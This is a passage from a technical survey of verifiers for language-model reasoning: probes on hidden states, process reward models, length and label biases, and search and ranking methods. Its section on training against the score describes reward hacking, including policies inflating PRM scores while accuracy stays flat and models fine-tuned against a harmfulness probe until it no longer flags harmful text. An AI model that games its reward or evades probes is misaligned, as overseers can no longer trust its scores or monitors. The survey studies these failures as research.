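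The hidden states may contain more information than these scores suggest. On about a third of the traces, only the probe in the first row or only the length rule was right. A perfect way of choosing between them would find about 64% of the fatal steps, although choosing perfectly between any two different guesses would improve on one to some extent. Averaging five probes beat the length rule by 2.6 points with one version of the training loss (95% interval 0.2 to 5.0) and by 1.7 points with another, where the interval included zero.

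An error in extracting the hidden states may also have lowered the probes' scores. Because of padding, the program read each state up to 512 tokens too early, and for about half of the traces the state for the final step came from an earlier step. The team did not repeat the experiments with the correct positions, but they suspect noisy labels matter more. If the labelled step is often off by several steps, even a probe that found the true faulty step would get a low score.

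Fatal steps also differ from invalid steps, so the failure to locate fatal steps doesn't contradict ReProbe's better-than-chance results for invalid ones.

### Why the fatal step depends on the future

Subhnil and colleagues also prove a limit on what a probe can learn from an unfinished trace. The best reachable value at a step includes the values at later steps, which lie outside the prefix that the probe reads. If those later values can differ between traces with the same prefix, no function of the prefix can always return the best reachable value, whatever its training labels or loss.

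Suppose that 100 traces share a prefix from which the model succeeds 5% of the time. In 25 of them, the model next finds a promising approach, which raises the continuation value to 0.2, and five of these succeed. The other 75 have no chance of success. Of the 95 traces that fail, 20 reached a value of 0.2 after the prefix, so recovery was still possible when the prefix ended, while in the other 75 it was already lost. A probe that reads the prefix gets the same input in all 95 cases, so its best estimate is a 79% chance that recovery is already lost.

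The team points out that the proof doesn't explain the poor results. They did not measure how much the later values vary. The probe trained on fatal steps also read completed traces, where all the later steps are available. And the limit matters less for pruning, which needs only the current continuation value. A program can sensibly stop a trace with a 5% chance of success without knowing whether recovery was lost at exactly this step.

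Locating an error can be harder to learn than rejecting a trace, even when a step's correctness doesn't depend on later steps. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that sees one trace at a time, makes a judgement and is then told the correct one. In one example, each step is a 0 or a 1 and is correct if it matches the same position in a secret string of length $L$.

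A learner that only has to accept or reject traces makes at most one mistake. It can reject every trace until it wrongly rejects a correct one, which reveals the whole secret. If the learner must locate the first error, an opponent who chooses the secret as the game goes on can force at least $L/2$ mistakes about the location, or ten for a 20-step trace. If the learner points to step 1, the opponent answers that step 1 was right and the first error is at step 2. If the learner points anywhere else, the opponent answers that step 1 was wrong. The opponent does the same with steps 3 and 4 in the next round, and so on.

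The example shows that the gap between the two tasks can grow with the length of the trace. But it is a worst case against an opponent, and it does not show what information a language model's hidden states contain. Rejecting everything would also be useless in practice until the first correct trace arrived.

### A signal from the first step

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that a linear probe on the last hidden state of a trace predicted whether Qwen2.5-3B's reasoning was wrong. The probe was trained on one trace for each of 100 MATH-500 problems and reached an AUROC of 0.95 on 200 other problems. The hidden state after the first step alone gave 0.79, while a classifier based on the words of that step gave 0.59. The model's stated confidence hardly differed between correct traces (4.87 out of 5) and wrong ones (4.55). The researchers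 concluded that models detect their own errors internally but don't express this in the text.

The two studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the result:

| | Subhnil and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues, main result |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Qwen3-4B and 8B, thinking mode | Qwen2.5-3B, no thinking mode |
| Problems | hard mathematics only | MATH-500, which ranges from easy to hard |
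| Traces per problem | usually four, sampled | one, always the most likely token |
| Length limit | 16,000 tokens | 512 or 1,024 tokens |
| Training traces | about 100,000 | 100 |
| Text baseline | eleven features of the whole trace | word frequencies in the first step |
| Probe's lead over text | 0.035 | 0.20 |

Leakage between training and test data is an unlikely explanation, because both studies kept training and test problems separate. Subhnil and colleagues also tried a split that let traces for the same problem appear in both sets, and AUROC rose by less than 0.01.

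The choice of generator explains some of the disagreement. The 0.95 is one of the highest results in Yuan and colleagues' study. On held-out problems, the same kind of probe reached 0.72 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 0.74 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.81 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.85 for a distilled reasoning model. The distilled model is the most similar of the four to Qwen3 in thinking mode, and its 0.85 is close to the 0.81 that Subhnil's team found.

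Unfinished traces may explain some of the highest AUROC values. Qwen2.5-72B had a cross-validated AUROC of 0.98 but solved only 33% of the problems, while the 7B model from the same family solved 62%. The larger model probably wouldn't do so much worse unless many of its solutions hit the length limit or had the wrong format. A probe that reads the last token could easily distinguish a trace that ends with an answer from one that stops in the middle. The researchers instead suggest that larger models represent their errors more linearly. The paper doesn't report how many traces reached the length limit, so the cause remains unclear.

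The text baseline was also weak. Word frequencies from a small sample of first steps contain little information about arithmetic, whereas the hidden state comes from an extensively pretrained model. The hidden state also depends on the problem statement, which the text classifier didn't see. The first-step result comes from only 89 traces and has a 95% interval from 0.63 to 0.84. On the same traces, the last token of the full trace gave an AUROC of only 0.80.

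### Separating the attempt from the problem

With one trace per problem, the main result can't separate errors from problem difficulty. Yuan and colleagues therefore ran a second test with five traces for each of 50 problems and compared correct and wrong traces on the same problem. For Qwen2.5-3B, wrong traces had error scores 0.55 standard deviations higher on average. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, this corresponds to a within-problem AUROC of about 0.65, far below 0.95. The same conversion gives 0.67 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.69 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.54 for Qwen2.5-14B. For the distilled reasoning model, wrong traces scored slightly lower than correct ones. Only 13 to 24 problems per model had both correct and wrong traces, so these estimates are rough.

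Bulut shows that problem difficulty alone can predict much of whether a trace succeeds. Using 192,000 public traces from DeepSeek-R1, he predicted each trace's outcome from the success rate of other attempts at the same problem, with an AUROC of 0.87 and no information from the trace itself. He then reconstructed an earlier experiment in which a probe predicted success from the first four tokens. The probe's AUROC was 0.85 when pooled across problems, but 0.496, no better than chance, among attempts at the same problem.

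He also tested two small models on new traces. Features of the problem predicted success with an AUROC of 0.83, and adding 15 summaries of the first 512 tokens, such as entropy and the geometry of the hidden states, raised this to 0.85. The interval for the gain ran from −0.05 to 0.17, so the test could have missed a moderate effect. The test also did not use the full hidden states.

In at least one setting, an early signal helps distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same problem. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, studied a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its layers four times for each token. Kirin applied a linear probe to the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on synthetic logic questions, using only traces that had not yet stated an answer. The probe's AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.52 for the model's confidence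 in its tokens. In 73 held-out pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, the probe scored the correct one higher 74% of the time.

This doesn't conflict with the result for four tokens. Kirin's traces had at most 448 tokens, so 48 tokens could be a substantial part of the reasoning and might already contain the decisive mistake. A language model fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens as text did about as well as the probe, so a capable model could get the information from the text. The weak text baseline is therefore a likely reason for the large gap that Yuan's team found. Kirin's within-question test on GSM8K was inconclusive.

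A signal from the first step would also be a poor guide to where an error occurs. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a farmer has 52 cows that each give 5 litres of milk a day. The model correctly works out 260 litres a day, then multiplies by 30 instead of 7 to get a week's milk. The error is in the second step, so a low score at the first would flag a valid step. For Qwen2.5-3B, the average scores of correct and wrong traces differed most at the first step. That pattern fits a score that predicts the outcome better than one that detects faulty steps, which should change when the error occurs.

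### Four attempts to use the signal

Yuan and colleagues also tried four ways of using their probe to improve the model's answers. All four failed or had little effect, and the researchers concluded that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". But only one of the attempts directly tests whether the signal works as a score.

- **Steering:** They subtracted the probe's error direction from the hidden states during generation. Accuracy changed by between −6 and +4 percentage points, depending on the model and the strength of the change.
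- **Selection:** They sampled up to 12 traces per problem and kept the one with the lowest error score.
- **Self-correction:** They asked the model to revise its answers. Revising every answer lowered accuracy by three points. Even when an oracle requested revisions only for wrong answers, accuracy rose by just one point.
- **Patching:** They replaced hidden states from wrong traces with states from correct ones, or blended the two. An equal blend lowered the 3B model's accuracy from 65% to 0%.

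Steering and patching test whether changing a hidden state repairs the reasoning. A verifier only needs to detect errors, not repair them. Self-correction failed even with perfect knowledge of which answers were wrong, so it tests the model's ability to revise rather than the quality of the probe.

The patching experiment was also very small. Its accuracies all match whole numbers of successes out of 23 traces for the 3B model and 15 for the 7B model. Subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, which would be a gain of two traces.

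Some changes to hidden states do improve answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) took states from written reasoning and inserted them one at a time into a run where the model had to answer immediately. They labelled each state by whether inserting it led to a correct answer, and used these labels to build a separate direction for each question. Rotating one state of the immediate-answer run towards this direction raised Llama-3.1-8B's mean accuracy over 25 tasks from 46% to 85%. Building the direction requires the correct answer, so the method can't be used to solve new problems. A direction averaged over all questions in a task had no effect, which may explain why Yuan's team had little success with a single error direction for all problems.

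The test that matters for a verifier is selecting a correct answer from several traces, and the probe did poorly at it. Given 12 traces from Qwen2.5-3B, it picked a correct answer 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. With Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 70%, slightly below a random choice. About 90% of the problems had at least one correct trace. A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 should do much better if that value held when comparing traces for the same problem. A within-problem AUROC of about 0.65 fits the results better.

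The researchers trained the probe on one trace per problem, so it had no examples of a correct and a wrong attempt at the same problem. HSRM and STEP learned from many traces per problem and did improve the choice of answers, so the probe's failure doesn't show that hidden states are useless for ranking.

A signal that mostly reflects difficulty can still help a program decide which questions to leave unanswered, because that decision requires comparing different problems. When Kirin used a probe to withhold the least promising 30% of answers, accuracy on the rest rose by 4.2 points. The same probe method was no better than simple text features at choosing among finished answers to one question, and Kirin's attempts to steer the model also failed.

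### The losses behind these probes

Most of these probes used pointwise losses. Mehrafarin and Konstas used logistic regression, as did Yuan and colleagues, while Zhang and colleagues used binary cross-entropy weighted to balance correct and wrong answers. Subhnil's team also tried a squared-error loss and got nearly the same results.

The probe trained directly on fatal steps has an objective closer to a ranking loss. As with a listwise loss, only differences between step scores within a trace matter, and training raises the fatal step's score relative to the others. But this teaches the probe to pick out one step, not to rank better reasoning above worse, and the targets came from noisy rollouts.

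Kirin trained one probe as a linear ranking head on pairs of candidate answers to the same question. Using states from layer 8, the probe picked the best candidate 40% of the time after the model's first pass through its layers and 63% after the third, compared with 28% by chance. The candidates were finished answers, and many of the wrong ones in mathematics and coding were correct answers that someone had deliberately corrupted. The result shows that a ranking head can work on frozen states, but it doesn't show that the head can find a faulty step.

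A ranking loss could help with the main confound in these studies, problem difficulty, because difficulty is the same for all attempts at a problem and cancels when a linear head's scores for two attempts are subtracted. Subhnil and colleagues sampled four traces per problem, which would provide suitable pairs wherever some attempts succeeded and others failed. Locating errors would also require pairs of steps.

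## Stress tests of step scores and the repairs they prompted

A verifier can do well on ordinary traces and still score steps for the wrong reasons. Stress tests check for this by changing one property of a step, such as its length, or by optimising hard for a high score. Most tests so far have used PRMs with retrained backbones and pointwise losses, so conclusions about small heads on frozen backbones, or about ranking losses, are mostly inferred from how those designs work.

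### Longer steps score higher

*CoLD* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a PRM prefers longer steps when the content stays the same. The team lengthened steps by repeating them or by having a language model rewrite them in more words, with instructions to keep any mistakes. The longer versions consistently scored higher. When the team checked 300 rewritten steps by hand, 95.3% had kept their meaning, so faulty rewriting can't explain the pattern.

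CoLD corrects the score by subtracting an estimate of what length contributes. A second model with 0.5 billion parameters reads the step with random noise added to its tokens, and training pushes its output $b$ to correlate with the step's length. If $r$ is the PRM's score and $\ell$ is the number of tokens, the corrected score is

$$r^*=(r-c)\,\sigma(b)-\alpha\,\ell.$$

With $c=1.1$ and $\alpha=0.0001$, the first term is negative because $r$ is below 1, and a larger $b$ lowers it further. For example, if a 20-token step scores 0.90 with $\sigma(b)=0.3$ and a 60-token version of it scores 0.95 with $\sigma(b)=0.5$, the corrected scores are −0.062 and −0.081, so the short version now ranks first. However, $c=0.7$ worked best for one generator. With that value, a larger $b$ raises the score of any step that the PRM rates above 0.7, so the formula is not purely a length correction.

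For each problem, the team gave the verifier eight traces and a lengthened copy of each. The table shows how often the verifier chose a correct trace.

| Generator | Data set | PRM alone | Correction, PRM fixed | Correction, PRM trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 44.8% | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | GSM-Plus | 71.0% | 72.1% | 73.8% |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | MATH-500 | 37.0% | 38.6% | 37.2% |
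| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | GSM-Plus | 59.5% | 59.8% | 61.4% |
| MuggleMath-13B | MATH-500 | 30.4% | 31.0% | 31.4% |
| MuggleMath-13B | GSM-Plus | 59.1% | 59.9% | 60.3% |

For Llama on MATH-500, joint training also cut the average length of the chosen trace from 556 to 313. A verifier could achieve much of that reduction just by preferring original traces to their padded copies, which wouldn't affect accuracy. Accuracy improves only when the correction changes the choice between different solutions. Llama's accuracy clearly improved, but the other two generators gained at most 1.9 points. When the penalty was too strong ($\alpha=0.1$), Llama's accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 38.8%, well below that of the uncorrected PRM.

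*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) found almost no length bias. Rewording traces and making them more or less verbose nearly always changed the scores of two PRMs, including Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, by less than 0.1. Yet when Zheng's team applied their correction to a Qwen2.5-Math-PRM without retraining it, accuracy on Llama's MATH-500 traces rose from 45.0% to 49.0%. Both results can be right, because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, and a shift far smaller than 0.1 can change which of two closely scored candidates ranks higher.

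A ranking loss probably doesn't remove length bias by itself. Problem difficulty cancels between two traces for the same problem, but their lengths usually differ. If wrong traces in the training data tend to be longer, the loss trains the head to score short ones higher. The loss also never compares a step with a padded copy of itself, because both have the same label. Freezing the backbone should make little difference, since a head may be able to read length from the hidden states. CoLD's version with a fixed PRM shows that length bias can be corrected without changing the verifier. But CoLD's estimator is more than 200 times the size of HSRM's head, so adding it to a small head would lose much of the saving in compute.

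### Most training steps are correct

In the step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected, 73.1% of steps are correct, but only 14.2% of complete traces are. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that training with cross-entropy on such imbalanced labels biases verifiers toward accepting plausible errors. If a step offers no evidence either way, the best prediction is 0.73, so a cut-off of 0.5 accepts it. The score falls below 0.5 only when the evidence favours an error by more than about 2.7 to 1.

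On PRMBench, a benchmark for detecting several kinds of faulty step, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 95% of the correct steps but also 69% of the wrong ones. The imbalance in training labels may not be the main cause, because this PRM was trained on a different data set. Also, a skewed base rate alone shifts all scores by the same amount in log-odds, and a higher cut-off would undo that shift.

The proposed repair, PRISM, fine-tunes the PRM with a pairwise loss on alternative next steps after the same prefix. The human labels provided about 26,000 such pairs. Adding pairs whose worse item is a premature step from later in the same solution, as in *Deductive Beam Search*, brought the total to about 220,000. Training starts with pairs that the PRM already scores far apart and moves on to closer ones.

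| Verifier | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original PRM | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| Pairwise loss, 12,000 pairs | 61.1% | 7.1% |
| Pointwise loss, augmented data (132,000 pairs) | 67.0% | 6.0% |
| PRISM, 132,000 pairs | 47.1% | 12.7% |

PRISM accepts far fewer wrong steps, but it rejects three times as many correct ones. Lowering every score would have a similar effect, though the team's tests at different cut-offs suggest that the trade-off also improved. The pointwise version shows that the extra data alone achieves little. In a separate comparison on identical data, the pairwise loss reduced the share of wrong steps accepted to 61.8%, compared with 67.3% for the pointwise loss. This is some of the more direct evidence for a ranking loss on steps, but it comes from a fine-tuned PRM.

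The training schedule also discards every pair in which the PRM scores the wrong step higher, because Agrawal and colleagues consider such pairs too hard to learn from. This is odd, since those pairs contain the clearest cases of the problem PRISM is supposed to fix.

Results on other tests are mixed. On ProcessBench, F1 after the last reported round of training was 0.6 points higher on GSM8K and 0.2 to 1.9 points lower on the three harder parts. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with PRISM as the reward scored 42.5% on GSM8K, compared with 31.2% with the original PRM, but it scored slightly lower on two of the other five benchmarks. The comparison doesn't include the model's scores before training, so it is unclear whether either reward helped.

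With a linear head on frozen features, the intercept should absorb most of the base rate, so class imbalance would hardly affect best-of-N selection. A pairwise loss removes the intercept. Weighting wrong steps more heavily, as ReProbe does, is a simpler remedy for imbalance when the goal is to flag errors at a fixed cut-off. PRISM's hard pairs would help a frozen head only if the hidden states already distinguish the two steps.

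### Wrong steps that later recover

Hard rollout labels mark a step correct if at least one continuation succeeds, so they accept most recoverable errors. For "18 − 2 = 14" in the pen trace, with a continuation value of 0.4, the chance that at least one of eight rollouts succeeds is $1-0.6^8$, or about 98%. Sampling more rollouts makes the label more likely to accept a wrong step. On difficult problems, all eight rollouts from a valid step may fail, and the label then marks the step wrong. *SCAN* (2025) attributes such errors mainly to the limitations of the model that writes the continuations.

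Zhang and colleagues trained a PRM on 860,000 rollout-labelled samples. On the OlympiadBench part of ProcessBench, it found the first faulty step in only 12.7% of flawed solutions and reported an error in 59% of flawless ones. A PRM trained on the same traces with labels from a language-model judge found the first faulty step in 24.7% of flawed solutions and reported an error in only 3% of flawless ones.

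Best-of-N can hide this weakness, because a trace with faulty steps and a right answer still counts as a success. On ProcessBench solutions with faulty steps and right answers, the Math-Shepherd PRM identified the error 14% of the time and Skywork-PRM-7B 28%. In four of the PRMs that Zhang's team examined, the lowest score fell on the last step in more than 40% of traces, so the choice among traces often depended on how the PRM scored the final answer.

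As a repair, the team kept only the samples for which rollouts and the judge placed the first error at the same step, which left about 40% of the data. A PRM trained on these samples found errors far better than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which uses this filter, scores an F1 of 73.5 on ProcessBench, while the judge model scores 61.2 when it does the task directly. A verifier trained on labels where two imperfect sources agree can therefore beat one of those sources.

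Results got worse as the team raised the threshold for counting a step as correct from one successful rollout in eight to seven in eight. This is probably because a stricter threshold marks many valid steps on hard problems as wrong.

A small head on a frozen backbone still trains on the same labels. It may be less able to memorise random mistakes, but recoverable errors are systematic, so it would probably still learn to accept them. A ranking loss could help if the pairs share a prefix and use estimated continuation values, as TreePLV's do. For example, after line 2, "18 − 2 = 16" might lead to the right answer in nine of ten rollouts and "18 − 2 = 14" in four of ten. Hard labels would mark both steps as correct, but comparing their values would still rank the correct step higher. A ranking loss built on hard labels, like PQM's, repeats the labels' errors.

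### Wider search finds more of the verifier's mistakes

Errors that are rare in a random sample of traces can become common among the highest-scoring ones. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared beam search with repeated sampling for two 7-billion-parameter generators. It measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct finished trace. Both methods returned the same number of finished traces, but beam search generated eight candidates for each trace at every step.

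On GSM8K, a PRM-guided search beat sampling by more than 20 points with one finished trace, but it was behind with 16 traces and trailed by about 5 points with 32. On MATH, it trailed by nearly 30 points with 32 traces. A verifier trained on final answers showed the same pattern. Its deficit grew from 3 points on the easiest MATH problems to 24 on the hardest, and to 33 when its training data left out the hardest level.

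Coverage favours repeated sampling to some extent because it rewards variety, and the prefixes that survive a beam search often share their early steps. It also ignores the task of choosing one of the 32 answers, which may be easier after a search. But poor selection by the verifier also played a large part. In 77–89% of the failed searches with the outcome-trained verifier, at some stage the verifier had at least one usable prefix to choose from and kept none. A prefix counted as usable if any of 4 or 16 rollouts from it succeeded, so lucky recoveries inflate this figure somewhat.

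A formula from Agrawal and colleagues shows why more samples can't always make up for a weak verifier. Suppose a share $p$ of traces is correct, and a verifier that only accepts or rejects traces accepts a share $f$ of the wrong ones and rejects a share $m$ of the correct ones. If a program picks at random among the accepted traces, its accuracy approaches

$$\frac{p(1-m)}{p(1-m)+(1-p)f}$$

as the number of samples grows. With $p=0.3$, $f=0.5$ and $m=0$, the limit is 46%. The team concludes that wrongly accepted traces cap accuracy, while wrongly rejected ones only slow progress towards the cap. The second half of this is true only if the verifier never accepts a wrong trace. With $m=0.2$, the limit falls to 41%.

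When a verifier gives continuous scores, accuracy can fall rather than level off as more traces are sampled. This happens if wrong traces are especially common among the very highest scores. Cobbe and colleagues saw such a drop beyond 400 traces.

Yu and colleagues tried two mild repairs. One samples prefixes at random, favoring those with higher scores. The other completes each prefix once and has the same verifier score the result. Random sampling worked better, raising the share of stages that kept a usable prefix by 1.6 to 11.8 percentage points. Gains were similar even at the highest temperature. If scores lie between 0 and 1, sampling at that temperature is almost uniform, so near-random selection kept a usable prefix more often than taking the verifier's top eight. The team tested these repairs only at individual selection stages, so their effect on final answers is unknown.

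Neither the ranking loss nor the frozen backbone clearly solves this problem. A pairwise loss improves the order of all pairs, but a wide search depends on the few highest scores. This may be one reason HSRM gained so little from using 64 candidates instead of 8. With frozen states, training several heads and averaging their scores takes little compute. Averaging would reduce errors that differ between heads, but not those they share.

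### Training against the score

Best-of-N picks from traces the generator has written, so it can make any trace at most N times as likely, or 64 times with 64 samples. Reinforcement learning changes the generator itself, usually with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the original model. The ideal result multiplies each trace's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the trace's score, apart from a normalising constant. With $\beta=0.05$, scoring a wrong trace 0.5 too high multiplies its probability relative to other traces by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

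Training also changes what the verifier has to judge. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that strong optimisation pushes outputs into regions that the evaluator's training data barely covered, where the score is least reliable. The result is usually called "reward hacking", in which the score rises but the quality it is meant to measure doesn't.

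Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME problems with PRM scores as the only reward. The scores rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%, and the team attributes 43% of the rise to style. One of the two PRMs led to elaborate but flawed solutions, and the other to short ones with little content. The setting is extreme because a model of this size solves few AIME problems, so training had little correct reasoning to reinforce. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports another type of reward hacking, in which models changed how they divided solutions into steps, writing more steps under one scoring rule and fewer under another.

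Training on step scores alone doesn't always fail. Cheng, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each of three rewards and tested it on five benchmarks. The model averaged 49.3% with PRM scores alone, 48.3% with final-answer checks alone, and 53.3% with both. But nearly all of the combination's lead comes from one benchmark, whose scores are consistent with a set of only 40 problems. On the other four, the three averages are within 0.7 points of each other. Checking final answers is still a sensible safeguard, since a persuasive but wrong solution can't pass the check.

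A ranking loss should offer no special protection here. It determines scores only up to a constant for each problem, which matters little for training methods such as GRPO that compare each trace's reward with the average for the same problem. But GRPO can't correct a reward that ranks a wrong trace above a right one. Whether a frozen backbone helps depends on which network supplies the hidden states during training.

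### When the generator changes under the head

Retraining the generator changes the hidden states it produces for the same text, so a head trained on the old states may score the new ones incorrectly. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) measured this during reinforcement learning on a coding reward. A probe fitted to the original model fell from 0.864 to 0.714. A probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half of the loss. The reward did not depend on the probe, so ordinary training can be enough to cause a mismatch.

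The mismatch can be worse when the probe's output is part of the training signal. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes fine-tuning against a fixed probe for harmful text. The probe's average score fell for both harmful and harmless text, until the probe no longer flagged any harmful completions. A new probe would still have told the two classes apart.

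A probe may stop working even when the model behaves well during training. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), one model never hacked its reward during a training run, yet its hidden states drifted steadily. The researchers expect that if the model had started hacking later, the probe would have misclassified the hacking.

Some kinds of drift could affect a threshold but not a ranking. If training adds the same vector $\delta$ to every hidden state, all scores from a linear head with weights $w$ change by $w\cdot\delta$. A fixed threshold may then fail, but best-of-N still picks the same trace. The ranking can change if the relevant direction rotates, and probes refitted during the fine-tuning against harmful text rotated by up to about 90 degrees.

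One repair is to keep a frozen copy of the original generator and read the states from that. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that a chat model won 90.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, when trained with features from a frozen copy, and 87.1% when the features came from the model being trained. The copy should add little computation during reinforcement learning, because the penalty for moving away from the original model already requires running that model on each trace. After deployment, the copy requires a second pass over the text, so the head loses its main saving. The alternative is to refit the head, which needs fresh traces and labels from the new generator.

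A frozen copy keeps the features stable but doesn't stop the generator from finding text that scores well for the wrong reasons. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), models trained on a harmlessness reward from a frozen copy kept their internal states closer to the original, and one model's activations stayed within 3% of their original size. After longer training, however, answers turned into lengthy moralising or repeated refusals, which the reward rated as harmless.

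### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

Correcting one flaw in a score can also lead training to exploit another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a general reward model, not a PRM, and added a length penalty. With the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, training left confidence and accuracy at their original levels. They point out that penalising length discourages hedging, so shorter answers can sound more confident.

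They also prove that scores on a fixed test set can't always distinguish a correction that removes a bias from one that moves it elsewhere. This holds even if the true quality of every test answer is known, because the test set doesn't show what a generator will write after optimisation. They recommend optimising against the corrected score, with best-of-N or a short training run, and measuring several other traits at the same time. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to rule out such a shift.

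A retest of one published length correction shows how pooled results can mislead. After the correction, the average size of the pooled correlation between reward and length across five reward models fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the models now favoured shorter answers, and in three of them this correlation was stronger than the original one.

Zheng's team tested CoLD under optimisation by using it as a training reward. Accuracy rose and solutions became shorter. The team didn't report confidence or other traits, so a shift to another bias remains possible.

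Freezing the backbone or using a ranking loss probably doesn't prevent such a shift. With a linear head, one could remove the direction in the hidden states that best predicts length, but training could then put more weight on other features correlated with length. Training on pairs of equal length has a similar limitation, because the loss can still reward any other trait that happens to differ between correct and wrong steps.

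## Comparisons with other verifier designs

A small head computes each score in one pass from states the backbone has already computed. It can't redo a calculation, read text that comes after the step or apply an exact rule, and its score may have no clear link to the final answer. Each of the other designs tries to remove one of these weaknesses. The experiments below mostly use fine-tuned PRMs as baselines, so none compares a design directly with STEP, ReProbe or HSRM.

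### Verifiers that write a critique first

A head can reject "18 − 2 = 14" only if the hidden states already contain some sign of the mistake. A verifier that writes text before judging can do the subtraction again. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, built such a verifier, ThinkPRM, by fine-tuning reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. ThinkPRM comments on each step, marks it correct or incorrect, and then answers "yes" or "no" to whether the whole solution is correct. The score is

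$$\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes})+P(\text{no})}.$$

So ThinkPRM writes a verdict on every step, but best-of-N uses only this one number per trace.

ThinkPRM's training critiques came from another model, QwQ-32B-Preview, which checked solutions from the dataset of Lightman and colleagues. The team kept only critiques that had the right format and whose verdicts all agreed with the human labels, which was about one in five. They trained ThinkPRM on 1,000 critiques, which cover about 8,000 step labels. As a baseline, they trained the same base model to output step scores directly, with cross-entropy on all 712,000 labels. ThinkPRM matched or beat this baseline in best-of-N on mathematics, and beat it in physics and coding, which neither had trained on.

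The difference in supervision is smaller than the label counts imply. ThinkPRM's training critiques average 1,037 tokens, so it also learned from about a million tokens of explanation by a strong reasoning model. The baseline may also have been at a disadvantage because the team ranked traces by its score for the last step, whereas Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that the minimum or product of the step scores works better for PRMs trained on human labels.

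The two verifiers also use very different amounts of compute. A model with 14 billion parameters needs about 5.6 trillion operations to read a 200-token solution and another 56 trillion to write a 2,000-token critique of it. HSRM's head needs about 42 million operations. Khalifa and colleagues matched compute only against other baselines. With equal compute for sampling and checking, ThinkPRM did about as well as a majority vote at small budgets and better at large ones. With the same number of tokens per critique, it scored 7.2 points higher on a subset of ProcessBench than its base model did when only prompted to judge.

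ThinkPRM's scores tend to cluster near 0 and 1, which makes it hard to choose among the best candidates. Averaging the scores of four critiques per candidate raised beam-search accuracy by more than five points, but took four times the verification compute. Once ThinkPRM marks a step incorrect, it is also more likely to mark later valid steps incorrect. The training data may contribute to this, because QwQ was prompted to stop at the first error, so its critiques probably contain few valid steps after an error.

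### A scalar score combined with voting

In *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested whether compute is better used for critiques or for more candidates. Their verifier is a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with a two-layer scoring head, trained with the same pairwise loss as HSRM plus a small penalty on the squared scores, which keeps them centred near zero. It scores whole solutions, using only the text after the thinking section.

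The 32-billion-parameter generator wrote 32 traces per problem. The team selected an answer in four ways:

| Selection rule | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 83.4% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
| Highest score (best-of-N) | 79.1% | 60.8% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
| Vote weighted by score | 85.6% | 68.8% | 67.5% | 65.0% |
| Pessimistic rule | 85.5% | 69.1% | 67.8% | 65.6% |

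On the three mathematics sets, the verifier did worse than a majority vote when it chose alone, but improved the vote when the team combined the two. The pessimistic rule takes the mean score $\bar s_a$ of the $n_a$ traces that give answer $a$ and subtracts a penalty for rare answers:

$$\bar s_a-\alpha\,\frac{\ln N}{n_a+1}.$$

Suppose there are eight traces for the pen problem. Five end in 16, with a mean score of 0.70, two end in 12, with a mean of 0.40, and one ends in 14, with a score of 0.95. Best-of-N picks 14. With $\alpha=0.5$, the pessimistic rule gives 0.53 for 16, 0.43 for 14 and 0.05 for 12, so it picks 16.

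This rule suits scores from a ranking loss because adding a constant to every score for a problem raises all the means equally and leaves the choice unchanged. A weighted vote adds up the scores for each answer, so adding a large positive constant to every score turns it into a plain majority vote. The pessimistic rule still needs an $\alpha$ that fits the scale of the scores.

The gains over a majority vote are less certain than the team's small reported intervals imply. Those intervals, at most 0.6 points either way, come from redrawing traces for the same problems, so they don't account for variation between problems. Each AIME contest has 30 problems, so a gain of 2.5 points amounts to less than one problem.

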